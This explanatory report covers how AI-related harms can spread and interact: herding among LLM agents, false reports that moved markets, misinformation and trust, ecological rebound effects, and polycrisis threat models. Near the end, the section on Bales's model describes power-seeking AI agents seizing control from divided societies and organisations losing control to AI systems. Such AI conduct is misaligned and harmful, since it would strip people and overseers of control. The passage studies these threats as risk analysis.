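AI agents can start information cascades among themselves. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, an experiment that Watts and two colleagues had run on people. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

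Seeing the counts moved the agents' choices away from their independent judgement about nine times as far as it had moved people's. When the list also put popular songs first, the agents' choices moved four times as far as people's. For all 13 models tested, the first 30 agents' choices then predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did. More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to real songs, while the agents only read lyrics.

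These results seem to contradict Hansen and Lee, whose language models copied less than finance professionals did. This may be because Hansen and Lee gave each model a private clue, whereas Hashemi's agents had only a title to go on when choosing songs to read. Test design also matters. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), herding shrank and sometimes vanished when agents had to infer other agents' opinions from a discussion instead of reading a tally. But ratings and download counts are tallies, so agents that use them may still herd.

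### False reports that moved markets

On 23 April 2013, someone took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted, at 1:07 p.m. according to KQED, that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 1% between 1:08 and 1:10 (Silverstein, 2013, *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking*). The S&P 500 companies briefly lost $136.5 billion in value (Business Insurance, *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*). The Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12, and the Dow had recovered by 1:13.

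Nothing in these reports suggests that AI wrote the message. Trading programs probably reacted to the words, but this is inferred from the speed of the fall. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the message never appeared on the agency's news wire. A trader could have spotted the hoax by checking there, but most of the fall was over within three minutes.

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 fell by 0.3%, and gold and US government bonds briefly rose, according to a fact check in the Dumas Clarion. AFP's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) reports that the dip lasted ten minutes and that many observers suspected an AI image. PolitiFact's Kertscher writes that local authorities had debunked the photograph within 20 minutes.

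Snopes says only that the photograph "may have" caused the dip. Share prices often move by 0.3% in a morning, but gold and bonds rose at the same time, which looks like a reaction to frightening news. Even if the image caused the whole dip, a single sentence from a trusted account caused a fall about three times as large in 2013.

The largest recent cases needed no AI either. On 7 April 2025, a report spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., according to GBH (2025). The report exaggerated a noncommittal answer by one of Trump's advisers (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*).

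The earliest post NBC News found on X naming the adviser appeared at 10:11, after prices had begun to move. CNBC then broadcast the claim while "chasing the news of the market moves", and Reuters copied it from CNBC. The rise in prices made the headline more believable, which gave investors more reason to buy. According to Viper Times, the gains had disappeared by 10:41, after the White House denied the claim.

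On 10 March 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrongly posted that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, which traders had expected to stay closed. US crude oil fell by as much as 19%, though prices had already been falling that day (Fortune, 2026). Wright blamed a miscommunication in his department, according to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026). A tool for detecting AI fakes would not have helped, because the account was genuine and the post was an ordinary mistake.

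A suspected AI image also stopped trains in northwest England in December 2025. After a small earthquake there, a picture on social media appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half to inspect it, delaying 32 services, according to 1News (2025). Nobody has confirmed where the image came from, according to CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025). Staff who doubted the image might still have halted the trains, because an unnecessary inspection does far less harm than running a train over a broken bridge.

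#### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Social media can also speed up a failure by spreading concerns that are true. Silicon Valley Bank had lost money on its bonds, and many of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, the largest one-day bank run in history, according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). The bank collapsed the next day.

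*Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023) reports that tweets containing the bank's stock-market ticker, which investors tend to use, jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March. Tweets with the bank's name followed roughly two and a half hours later. This order fits a warning that passed from investors to a wider public, though the timing alone doesn't show that one group's tweets caused the other's.

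*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared other US banks by how much Twitter users had discussed them before the run. The most-discussed third lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock-market value than the rest, a difference that neither bond losses nor uninsured deposits explained. Heavily discussed banks also lost uninsured deposits faster, and Twitter made the most difference at banks whose finances were already weak. Because the researchers measured exposure before the run, the result does not merely reflect people tweeting about banks in trouble.

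The tweets were therefore one link in a cascade that began with real losses, and the studies do not attribute any of it to AI. False posts about a healthy bank might have done less damage. But while the Dow recovered within minutes of the false AP post, a correction no longer restores a bank's finances once withdrawals have forced it to sell assets at a loss.

### From unreliable information to weaker cooperation

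People quickly stopped believing most of the false reports because a source they trusted denied them. If people no longer trusted the Associated Press, the White House or the fire department, the next false report might last longer. For harm to spread through this slower pathway, unreliable information has to reduce trust, and lower trust has to weaken people's response to a shared problem.

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. Deceptive versions didn't fool more viewers, but they left more of them unsure what to believe, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. That distrust may be reasonable, since social media carries many fakes, but it becomes harmful when it extends to sources that deserve trust.

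*Misinformation in Action* (Ognyanova et al., 2020) combined surveys with records of Americans' web browsing. People who visited fake news sites later trusted mainstream media less, whatever their politics, but the moderates and conservatives among them came to trust political institutions more, when a Republican was president. False stories can therefore move trust from one institution to another, though the study was observational, so something else may have changed both people's browsing and their trust.

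Warnings about AI can also reduce trust. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-written article influenced their reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning them in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, but only a correction combined with a warning eliminated it.

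The evidence for the second step comes mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another more. If the link were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and raising trust between people in the same way would have prevented about 40%. Countries with high trust differ from others in many other ways, so these figures may be too high.

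False claims can also weaken cooperation directly. *Measuring the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Vaccination Intent in the UK and USA* (Loomba et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to see either false or accurate posts about vaccines. The false posts reduced the share who said they would definitely get vaccinated by about six percentage points in each country. The experiment measured intentions immediately after reading, and some people may have changed their minds before an appointment.

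These studies support separate links in the pathway, mostly using material made by people rather than AI. None follows the same population from AI-generated falsehoods through lost trust to a failed response, so the complete pathway is still a conjecture.

#### Whether AI makes misinformation much worse

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They expect cheaper production to make little difference because false stories were already plentiful and free. The average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions reads most of them, and that group has never had trouble finding more.

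They doubt that better fakes will matter much either. Forgers could already use Photoshop, and AI can also improve reliable journalism. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for the overall effect to favour misinformation. Personalised falsehoods still have to reach the right people, and targeted political messages have had small effects. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, later reached a similar conclusion about voting.

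Newer work supports the argument on personalisation but weakens it on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Tailoring the conversation to the person made little difference. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, though, so the experiments don't show how a propagandist would get people to do so.

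Simon and his co-authors based their case mainly on what people in wealthy democracies read and believe on average, and they acknowledge that AI might do more harm elsewhere. Averages are also less informative about breaking news, when many people want facts that nobody has yet. After the murders of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect, and riots followed. Alan Turing Institute researchers found signs that AI had helped produce and repackage such stories, mainly to earn advertising money, according to Newswav's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. People could have invented the name without AI, and many shared it because it fitted what they already believed, so the riots don't show how much AI added.

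A market or a railway can react to a false report before most people have seen it. In Lancaster, one doubtful picture was enough to stop the trains, whether or not the public believed it. Evidence that most people rarely see or believe misinformation is therefore reassuring about elections and public opinion, but much less so about organisations that must act within minutes.

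## Ecological pathways: indirect effects on climate, water and living systems

AI adds to ecological damage directly, by using electricity, water and land, and indirectly, by changing what other industries produce and how they produce it. This damage may take decades to appear and centuries to undo, whereas a false report can move a market within three minutes.

Data centres' direct use of resources is easier to measure than their indirect effects. They used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's total, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at 448 TWh. According to Zawya, AI accounted for about a fifth of that, and the data centres consumed 4.5 trillion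 litres of water. The land footprint of their electricity will exceed 14,500 square kilometres by 2030, according to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026).

An energy source that is better for the climate can be worse for water and land. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70% on average, but multiplies its water footprint by more than 30 and its land footprint by 100. The burden of data centres also varies by place. They used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, but the IEA expects them to cause only about 2% of the world's power-sector emissions in 2035. Because that global share is so small, AI's effect on other industries, good or bad, could easily matter more than its own footprint.

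### A framework for indirect effects

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) sets out a framework with three levels. Structural conditions are the circumstances in which companies build and use AI. A few firms hold most of the power, regulation lags, markets reward growth, and outsiders can't see how the systems work. Amplification mechanisms are the ways AI then adds to environmental harm. Manifested impacts are the observable results, such as polluted water, lost local knowledge, and food systems that cope less well with shocks.

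The impacts can reinforce their own causes. For example, AI-targeted advertising may increase consumption, and companies can spend the profits on better targeting.

Schön and colleagues based the framework on a literature review and six interviews, two each on farming and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They describe the interviews as illustrations, so the framework is mostly expert judgement about where to look. The evidence for its seven mechanisms is uneven.

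| Mechanism | How it adds to harm | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound effects | Savings make an activity cheaper, so people do more of it | Observation: Meta's electricity use for AI kept rising despite efficiency gains. Expert judgement for farming and oil |
| Path dependence | AI keeps a polluting industry competitive for longer | Expert judgement, partly by analogy with fracking |
| Infrastructure integration | AI connects systems that used to be separate, so faults can spread further | Observation that industries are adopting AI; expert judgement that this will cause cascades |
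| Competing objectives | AI maximises output or profit and ignores environmental costs | Observation: a maker of waste-sorting robots adjusts speed and purity to suit each customer |
| Algorithmic bias | A model trained in one setting works badly in another | Observation: a sorting model failed at a second plant not far away. Hypothesis for small farms |
| Information effects | False claims weaken support for environmental policy | Observation: chatbots cited non-existent sources on climate change. Expert judgement on the effect on policy |
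| Digital solutionism | Faith in AI delays other remedies | Expert judgement |

Several of these mechanisms could combine in oil and gas. A petroleum engineer told Schön and colleagues that India's state oil company had used AI to choose three drilling sites, and all three wells were productive. Some data centres are being built with their own gas-fired power stations, which the IEA expects to supply 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. AI could therefore make gas cheaper to find while adding to the demand for it.

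Nobody seems to have measured how strong this loop is. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, a 2026 review of the research, found no studies that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces industries with high emissions. Three successful wells are also weak evidence of how often AI-guided drilling succeeds.

#### One error on many farms

Schön and colleagues warn that dependence on a shared model can spread one flaw across many places. Suppose 400 farms of equal size near Eastwater each use a different AI adviser to decide how much fertiliser to apply. If the advisers' errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 20%, they mostly cancel out, and the error in the total has a standard deviation of 20%/√400, or 1%. If all the farms use one adviser that recommends 10% too much, the total is 10% too high, which is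 an example of a common-cause failure.

The warning is expert judgement, and the most relevant case in the assessment partly counts against it. A waste-robotics company tried to build one model for every kind of waste everywhere, but changed its strategy when models failed to transfer between waste plants. Its customers notice mistakes quickly because buyers return badly sorted material, whereas farmers may get no such feedback when excess fertiliser is building up in a lake.

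### When savings lead to more use

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency leads to more activity, which cancels some or all of the expected saving. The economist William Jevons described it in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. The effect can be direct, as when cheaper deliveries lead people to order more often. It can also be indirect, as when people use the money they save to buy flights, or economy-wide, when higher productivity raises consumption generally.

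Suppose Eastwater's farms grow 100,000 tonnes of vegetables a year, and 2.8 tonnes of phosphorus from their fertiliser wash into the town's lake. An AI system then cuts fertiliser use and phosphorus runoff per tonne of vegetables by 20%. The table shows what happens if the farms also grow more.

| Increase in output | Phosphorus reaching the lake each year | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|
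| None | 2.24 tonnes | 0% |
| 10% | 2.46 tonnes | 40% |
| 25% | 2.80 tonnes | 100% |
| 40% | 3.14 tonnes | 160% |

If the system also lowers the price of vegetables by 10%, sales must rise by 2.5% for each 1% fall in price to cancel the whole saving. World demand for food responds much less than that, but a single valley can increase its sales a lot by taking customers from its competitors. Those competitors then grow fewer vegetables, so pollution may fall worldwide while it rises in Eastwater, and a global average would hide the harm to the lake.

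The growth in AI's electricity use looks partly like a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency lowers costs and so increases use. The energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) notes that Google reported a 33-fold fall in one year in the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. AI also became more capable, and some people would have used it more even if its cost had stayed the same. To estimate the rebound, researchers would need to separate that growth in use from the growth caused by lower costs.

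*Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues from business incentives, not measurements, that companies will keep turning savings into growth, because each saving makes it affordable to add AI to another product. The IEA estimates that AI-driven economic growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035.

### From cheaper vegetables to a murky lake

Whether the extra phosphorus matters depends on the lake. Rocha and Crépin (2025), in *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts*, use an equation that, for a single lake, becomes

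d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *sx* + *vx*^α/(*z*^α + *x*^α)

Here *x* is the phosphorus in the water and *u* is the amount that arrives each year. The term *sx* is the amount that settles or otherwise leaves the water. The last term is the phosphorus that the mud releases back. This release is small in a clear lake, rises steeply as *x* approaches *z*, and levels off at *v*. It is an amplifying feedback, because phosphorus in the water makes the mud release more.

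Suppose that *s* is 0.7 a year, *v* is 10 tonnes a year, *z* is 10 tonnes and α is 4. These values are invented. With 2.8 tonnes arriving each year, below the threshold of 3.05, the lake settles at 4.6 tonnes and stays clear. If Eastwater's farms increase their output by 40%, 3.14 tonnes arrive a year, and the lake eventually settles at about 17 tonnes, thick with algae.

The change is slow at first. The lake holds 6.0 tonnes after ten years and 7.2 after twenty, but it passes 10 tonnes in year 26 and reaches about 16 by year 31. Someone who measured the water every year would see two decades of mild deterioration followed by a collapse, although the farms' behaviour had not changed since the first year.

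The damage becomes hard to reverse before the collapse is obvious. Until about year 22, the lake would recover if the farms returned to their original runoff of 2.8 tonnes a year. After that, they would have to cut runoff below 1.65 tonnes a year, 41% less than before they adopted AI. Yet in year 22 the lake holds less than half the phosphorus it will eventually contain. Most power cuts are different, because removing the fault and repairing the equipment restores service.

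The single AI adviser that recommends 10% too much fertiliser could also tip the lake. Even if output did not increase, it would raise runoff from 2.8 to 3.08 tonnes, just over the threshold.

The damage could then feed back into the economy. Fish die, the town pays more to treat its water, and insurers raise premiums for fishing businesses or stop covering them. The price of fish rises while vegetables stay cheap. None of this affects the farms unless they depend on the lake or have to pay for the pollution. If they do, higher costs may lead them to plant less, which would weaken the feedback loop, or to farm more land to recover their income, which would strengthen it.

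That last part of the pathway is conjecture, but ecological collapses do have large economic effects. Rocha and Crépin note that the collapse of North Atlantic cod put more than 35,000 jobs at risk in 400 coastal communities. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet quantified any large-scale disruption of ecosystems from AI.

### How one ecological collapse can lead to another

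Eastwater's lake has undergone a regime shift, a large, abrupt and lasting change in how an ecosystem works. Regime shifts can affect one another. *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales* (Rocha, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) looked for possible connections among 30 types, including the loss of coral reefs and the change from rainforest to savannah.

The researchers used a database that draws on more than 300 case studies and over 1,000 scientific papers. For each type of regime shift, they turned a diagram of its causes into a network, in which a link meant that at least one paper gave some evidence for a causal relationship. They then compared pairs of networks, looking for three patterns. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Contagious collapses* (2018) explains these patterns.

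- **Domino effects** run one way. Nutrient pollution can remove the oxygen from coastal water, for example, and the loss of oxygen can weaken nearby coral reefs.
- **Hidden feedbacks** run both ways, so researchers who study either ecosystem alone can't see them.
- **Shared drivers** affect both ecosystems. Climate change can damage tropical reefs and the Arctic at the same time, although neither harms the other. The researchers used this common-cause pattern as a comparison.

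They found at least one plausible structural connection in 45% of the pairs. The method identifies routes by which an effect could travel but doesn't estimate its strength or likelihood, so the result doesn't mean that 45% of regime shifts trigger another. *Network resilience* (2020) also points out that some effects make another shift less likely.

Rocha and Crépin used the same 30 networks to ask how many variables a manager would have to influence to steer each system. For the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the manager would have to influence at least 40% of the variables, rising to an average of 49% when the collapse was paired with other regime shifts. Pairs that formed new feedbacks were harder to manage, while pairs with shared drivers were easier because one action, such as reducing fertiliser, helped with both.

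Rocha and Crépin also simulated thousands of networks of connected ecosystems. Denser connections helped polluted lakes recover but made recovery less likely for overharvested populations. Many networks recovered only partly, even though the simulated manager knew at the start which places to treat. They suggest that the flows between places changed direction, which changed the best places to treat.

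### Climate tipping elements

Climate scientists study similar links between tipping elements, large parts of the climate system that can change state once they pass a threshold. One is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries heat north. Meltwater from Greenland can slow the AMOC, which would shift tropical rainfall. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) explains that the southern Amazon might then get more rain and the northern Amazon less.

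A weaker AMOC could therefore protect one part of the forest while damaging another. An earlier assessment of five tipping elements, cited in *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon* (2025), concluded that the overall effect on the rainforest was uncertain. The forest is under pressure in any case. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reports an estimate that 10–47% of it could face several kinds of disturbance at once by 2050, though not all of this area would necessarily collapse.

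Whether the collapse of one tipping element causes another to collapse depends on the strength of the link between them and on how fast each one changes. Mathematical models in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) show that the second element does not collapse if the link is weak enough. Collapse is harder to avoid when the second element changes faster than the first, as the AMOC changes faster than Greenland's ice sheet. Melting in West Antarctica may help stabilise the AMOC, so the order and timing of the two ice sheets' decline could affect whether it collapses.

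These delays complicate plans to temporarily exceed a temperature limit. The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to the IEA outlook described by Evans (2026), in *IEA*. Warming could still return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades above that level and a peak of 1.7°C. A slow tipping element might survive a short overshoot, as Eastwater's lake could survive 22 years of excess phosphorus. But if the element passed its point of no return during the overshoot, lowering the temperature to 1.5°C might not restore it.

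AI is one of many influences on these systems, through its own emissions and its effect on emissions from other sources. Investigators traced crashed computers to CrowdStrike's update within hours. If part of the Amazon died, they could only estimate how much AI had changed the odds of that happening, because they could not remove AI's share of past emissions and see whether the forest recovered.

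### When the benefits outweigh the harms

AI can also reduce environmental damage. In 2016 Google's DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling in a data centre by up to 40%. In 2023 Google and American Airlines reported on 70 test flights whose pilots used AI forecasts to avoid creating contrails, the trails of ice cloud behind aircraft that trap heat. These flights reduced contrails by 54% compared with similar flights, but burned 2% more fuel.

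Broader evidence is weaker. In the review that found no studies of AI's effect on high-emission industries, 42% of the studies of particular applications reported improvements in companies' environmental performance. Many of those studies measured AI adoption only indirectly, so better-run companies may have been more likely both to adopt AI and to pollute less.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. AI-driven growth is estimated to add 1–4% to demand, not counting the energy data centres themselves use. The two estimates depend on different assumptions, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but they are close enough in size that it is unclear whether AI will raise or lower energy use overall.

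A benefit is more likely to last when AI doesn't make the harmful activity cheaper. Avoiding contrails adds slightly to the cost of a flight, so it gives airlines no reason to fly more. The effect of finding methane leaks is less clear, because a gas company can sell the gas it saves. Recycling helps only if recycled material replaces new material. One waste expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues described a pessimistic case in which manufacturers use all the new material they can get and make additional products from the recycled material.

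Where AI makes an activity cheaper, the outcome depends largely on whether anything limits the total. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth. Rocha, Peterson and Biggs (2015) found in *Regime shifts in the anthropocene* that action on local causes can lower the risk of many ecosystem regime shifts even if global causes continue. If Eastwater capped phosphorus runoff at 2.8 tonnes a year, its farms could use AI to grow 25% more vegetables and the lake would stay clear.

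## How harms in different domains reinforce each other

A power cut that would be a nuisance in a town where everything else works can do far more harm in one that has run out of money and whose residents no longer believe official announcements. A polycrisis is a set of causally linked crises in several systems that do more harm together than they would apart. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced the word in the 1990s, and it became common after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023.

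### Slow stresses and fast triggers

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) recommends a scheme from polycrisis research that divides the causes of a crisis into stresses and triggers. A stress, such as growing debt or a warming climate, builds up slowly and weakens the dampening feedback that normally keeps a system stable. A trigger is a sudden event that pushes the weakened system out of its usual state. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stress was banks' years of buying securities based on overpriced houses, and the trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

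Crises in different systems can be linked in the same ways as ecological collapses, through shared causes, domino effects and two-way feedback. A shared cause may be a stress or a trigger. An ageing population, for example, raises demand for health care and shrinks the workforce that pays for it. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system may add to the stresses on another or immediately trigger a crisis there. Feedback occurs when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals, because overwhelmed hospitals are less able to control the pandemic.

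Governments can stop a domino effect by protecting the system that would fail next. When two crises keep worsening each other, governments may have to deal with both at once.

### Food, energy and debt after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 affected systems already under stress. Many governments had borrowed heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic, Europe depended on Russian gas, and Russia and Ukraine together supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports. The war and the sanctions that followed disrupted fuel and grain supplies, so the invasion triggered both an energy crisis and a food crisis.

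The energy crisis then worsened the food crisis. Manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, so several European plants cut production when gas became expensive, and farmers paid more for fertiliser. Higher food and fuel prices also added to inflation, and central banks raised interest rates to control it. Poor countries with debts in dollars therefore paid more for their imports and their loans at the same time.

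Some governments worsened the food crisis while trying to protect their own people. India, for example, banned most wheat exports in May 2022. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that such trade restrictions usually push world prices up further, which gives other governments a reason to impose restrictions too.

Sri Lanka suspended payments on its foreign debts in April 2022. It had so little foreign currency that it could hardly import fuel, and mass protests drove its president from office in July. The shortage had begun before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, after large tax cuts and the loss of tourists during the pandemic. A 2021 ban on chemical fertiliser had also reduced the country's harvests. The war probably hastened and deepened the crisis.

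There was also dampening feedback. World food prices peaked in March 2022 and then fell for twelve months in a row. High prices encourage farmers to plant more and buyers to use less, and an agreement in July reopened some of Ukraine's ports.

Critics of the word "polycrisis" suspect that it only names a run of bad luck, and chance does produce such runs. Suppose the world has eight major systems, each in crisis one year in five, independently of the others. At least three would be in crisis together in about 20% of years, and people living through one of those years might easily believe that the crises were connected.

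As in Eastwater, failures can coincide without being connected. To show a connection, researchers have to find a link without which one of the crises would have done less harm. Fertiliser prices linked the energy and food crises of 2022 in this way. The case for a link to Sri Lanka's default is weaker, because the country might have defaulted even without the war in Ukraine.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

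Two philosophers have used similar ideas to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, whether or not anyone survives. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, and argues that AI could cause the accumulative kind.

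1. Many AI systems cause local disruptions, such as fraud, intrusive surveillance and job losses, none of which threatens humanity by itself.
2. These disruptions spread between economic, political and military systems and amplify one another.
3. As the damage builds up, the systems become less able to correct themselves.
4. Once they are fragile enough, a modest shock can start cascading failures among them.
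5. The resulting collapse could be impossible to recover from.

Kasirzadeh concludes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a superintelligent machine or any single decisive event.

This example, with invented figures, shows how a shock that was once harmless can become unmanageable. Eastwater's council can resolve ten incidents a week, and six ordinary ones arrive. Every ten unresolved incidents also cause one new incident a week, for example because a broken phone line delays other repairs. A storm then adds 15 incidents. The table shows how long the council takes to clear them if the town also has zero to three AI-related problems, such as voice-cloning fraud, hacked home devices and wrongly refused benefits, each of which adds one incident a week.

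| AI-related problems in the town | Time to clear the backlog after the storm |
|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks |
| One | 8 weeks |
| Two | 15 weeks |
| Three | Never; about 70 incidents are unresolved after half a year |

The council can cope with any two of the problems. With all three, it can handle only one incident a week beyond its usual work, but the storm's 15 incidents cause 1.5 new ones a week, so the backlog grows. There was no backlog before the storm, so counting unresolved incidents would not have shown how fragile the town had become.

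Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets and lead to riots, distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

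The triggering attack causes blackouts across three continents, which would be a disaster even without the earlier damage, so the scenario doesn't show how much that damage contributed. A modeller could measure this by simulating the same attack with and without the other harms.

Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment and doesn't predict when or whether it will happen. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and says researchers still need to model the feedback and test the models against historical data and experiments. She doesn't dismiss decisive catastrophes either. She wants both central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that watch for accumulating harm in particular sectors.

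Her argument depends most on the claim that societies will lose resilience faster than they rebuild it, because a modest shock stays modest if they keep up with the damage. The evidence for this claim is thin. An expert on food and water security told Schön and colleagues that heavy reliance on any one technique reduces resilience, which comes from having a variety of crops, methods and tools. That is a sensible judgement about farming, but it doesn't measure a decline in whole societies. Existing studies of AI's effects on jobs and trust don't follow such a decline to a collapse either.

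### Bales's polycrisis threat model

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) starts from a world much like today's, but with more capable and more widely used AI. In this world, many governments and companies share power, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. Bales's argument has three premises.

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
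2. Interactions between these harms will make the total much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

If all three premises are true, AI will lead to an existential catastrophe through a polycrisis. Bales argues only that each premise is plausible enough to deserve study, and doesn't claim that such a catastrophe is more likely than not. He compares his approach to NASA's when it examines how a space mission could fail.

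Bales supports the premise about interactions with a general mechanism instead of comparing the harms pair by pair. He argues that some harms damage a society's ability to solve problems of any kind. Unemployment and inequality can lead to political conflict that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust money, staff and public morale, much as the peaks of COVID-19 left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power may have the least reason to act. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

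Such harms would reduce how many incidents Eastwater's council can resolve each week. If political conflict cut this number from ten to seven, the backlog after the storm would grow even if the town had no other AI-related problem.

Bales then describes three ways in which this weakened society could suffer a permanent catastrophe:

- **Concentrated power.** A few rulers, companies or countries gain most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep control.
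- **Loss of control to AI systems.** Competition pushes organisations to hand over their decisions, and those that stop using AI lose to their rivals. The systems may pursue the interests of a narrow group or a crude target such as GDP.
- **AI takeover.** Power-seeking AI agents find it easier to seize control because people have already given them much of the power and are too divided to resist.

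Bales argues that AI could make some states too weak to solve their problems and others strong enough to control everybody, so both harms could occur even though they seem to be in tension. A single state could also suffer both, if it becomes weak and falls to a coup, and its new rulers then use AI to tighten their control.

Bales deliberately leaves out much that could reduce the harm, because he wants to understand how things could go severely wrong. For example, AI may help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, and a dramatic accident may prompt regulation that prevents other harms. Omitting such possibilities is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but anyone estimating the probability of a polycrisis would have to include them.

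### Whether societies would correct the damage

People who notice that something is harming them usually try to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh for including feedback that makes risks grow but not feedback that holds them back. He expects organised resistance to AI, and compares it to that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. In 2023, striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the outcome to vary between countries. For example, the European Union's social protections may absorb job losses better than those of the United States.

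His criticism of Kasirzadeh goes a little too far. In her account, societies can correct themselves at first but gradually lose that ability, with temporary recoveries. But she doesn't fully explain why people who could see their institutions failing would not repair them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. These systems normally keep one another in check. For example, governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. The paper gives three reasons why these checks might fail.

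The connections between societal systems can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway government policy and public attitudes. If AI companies grew richer as workers grew poorer, the companies could use their wealth in the same way to prevent regulation.

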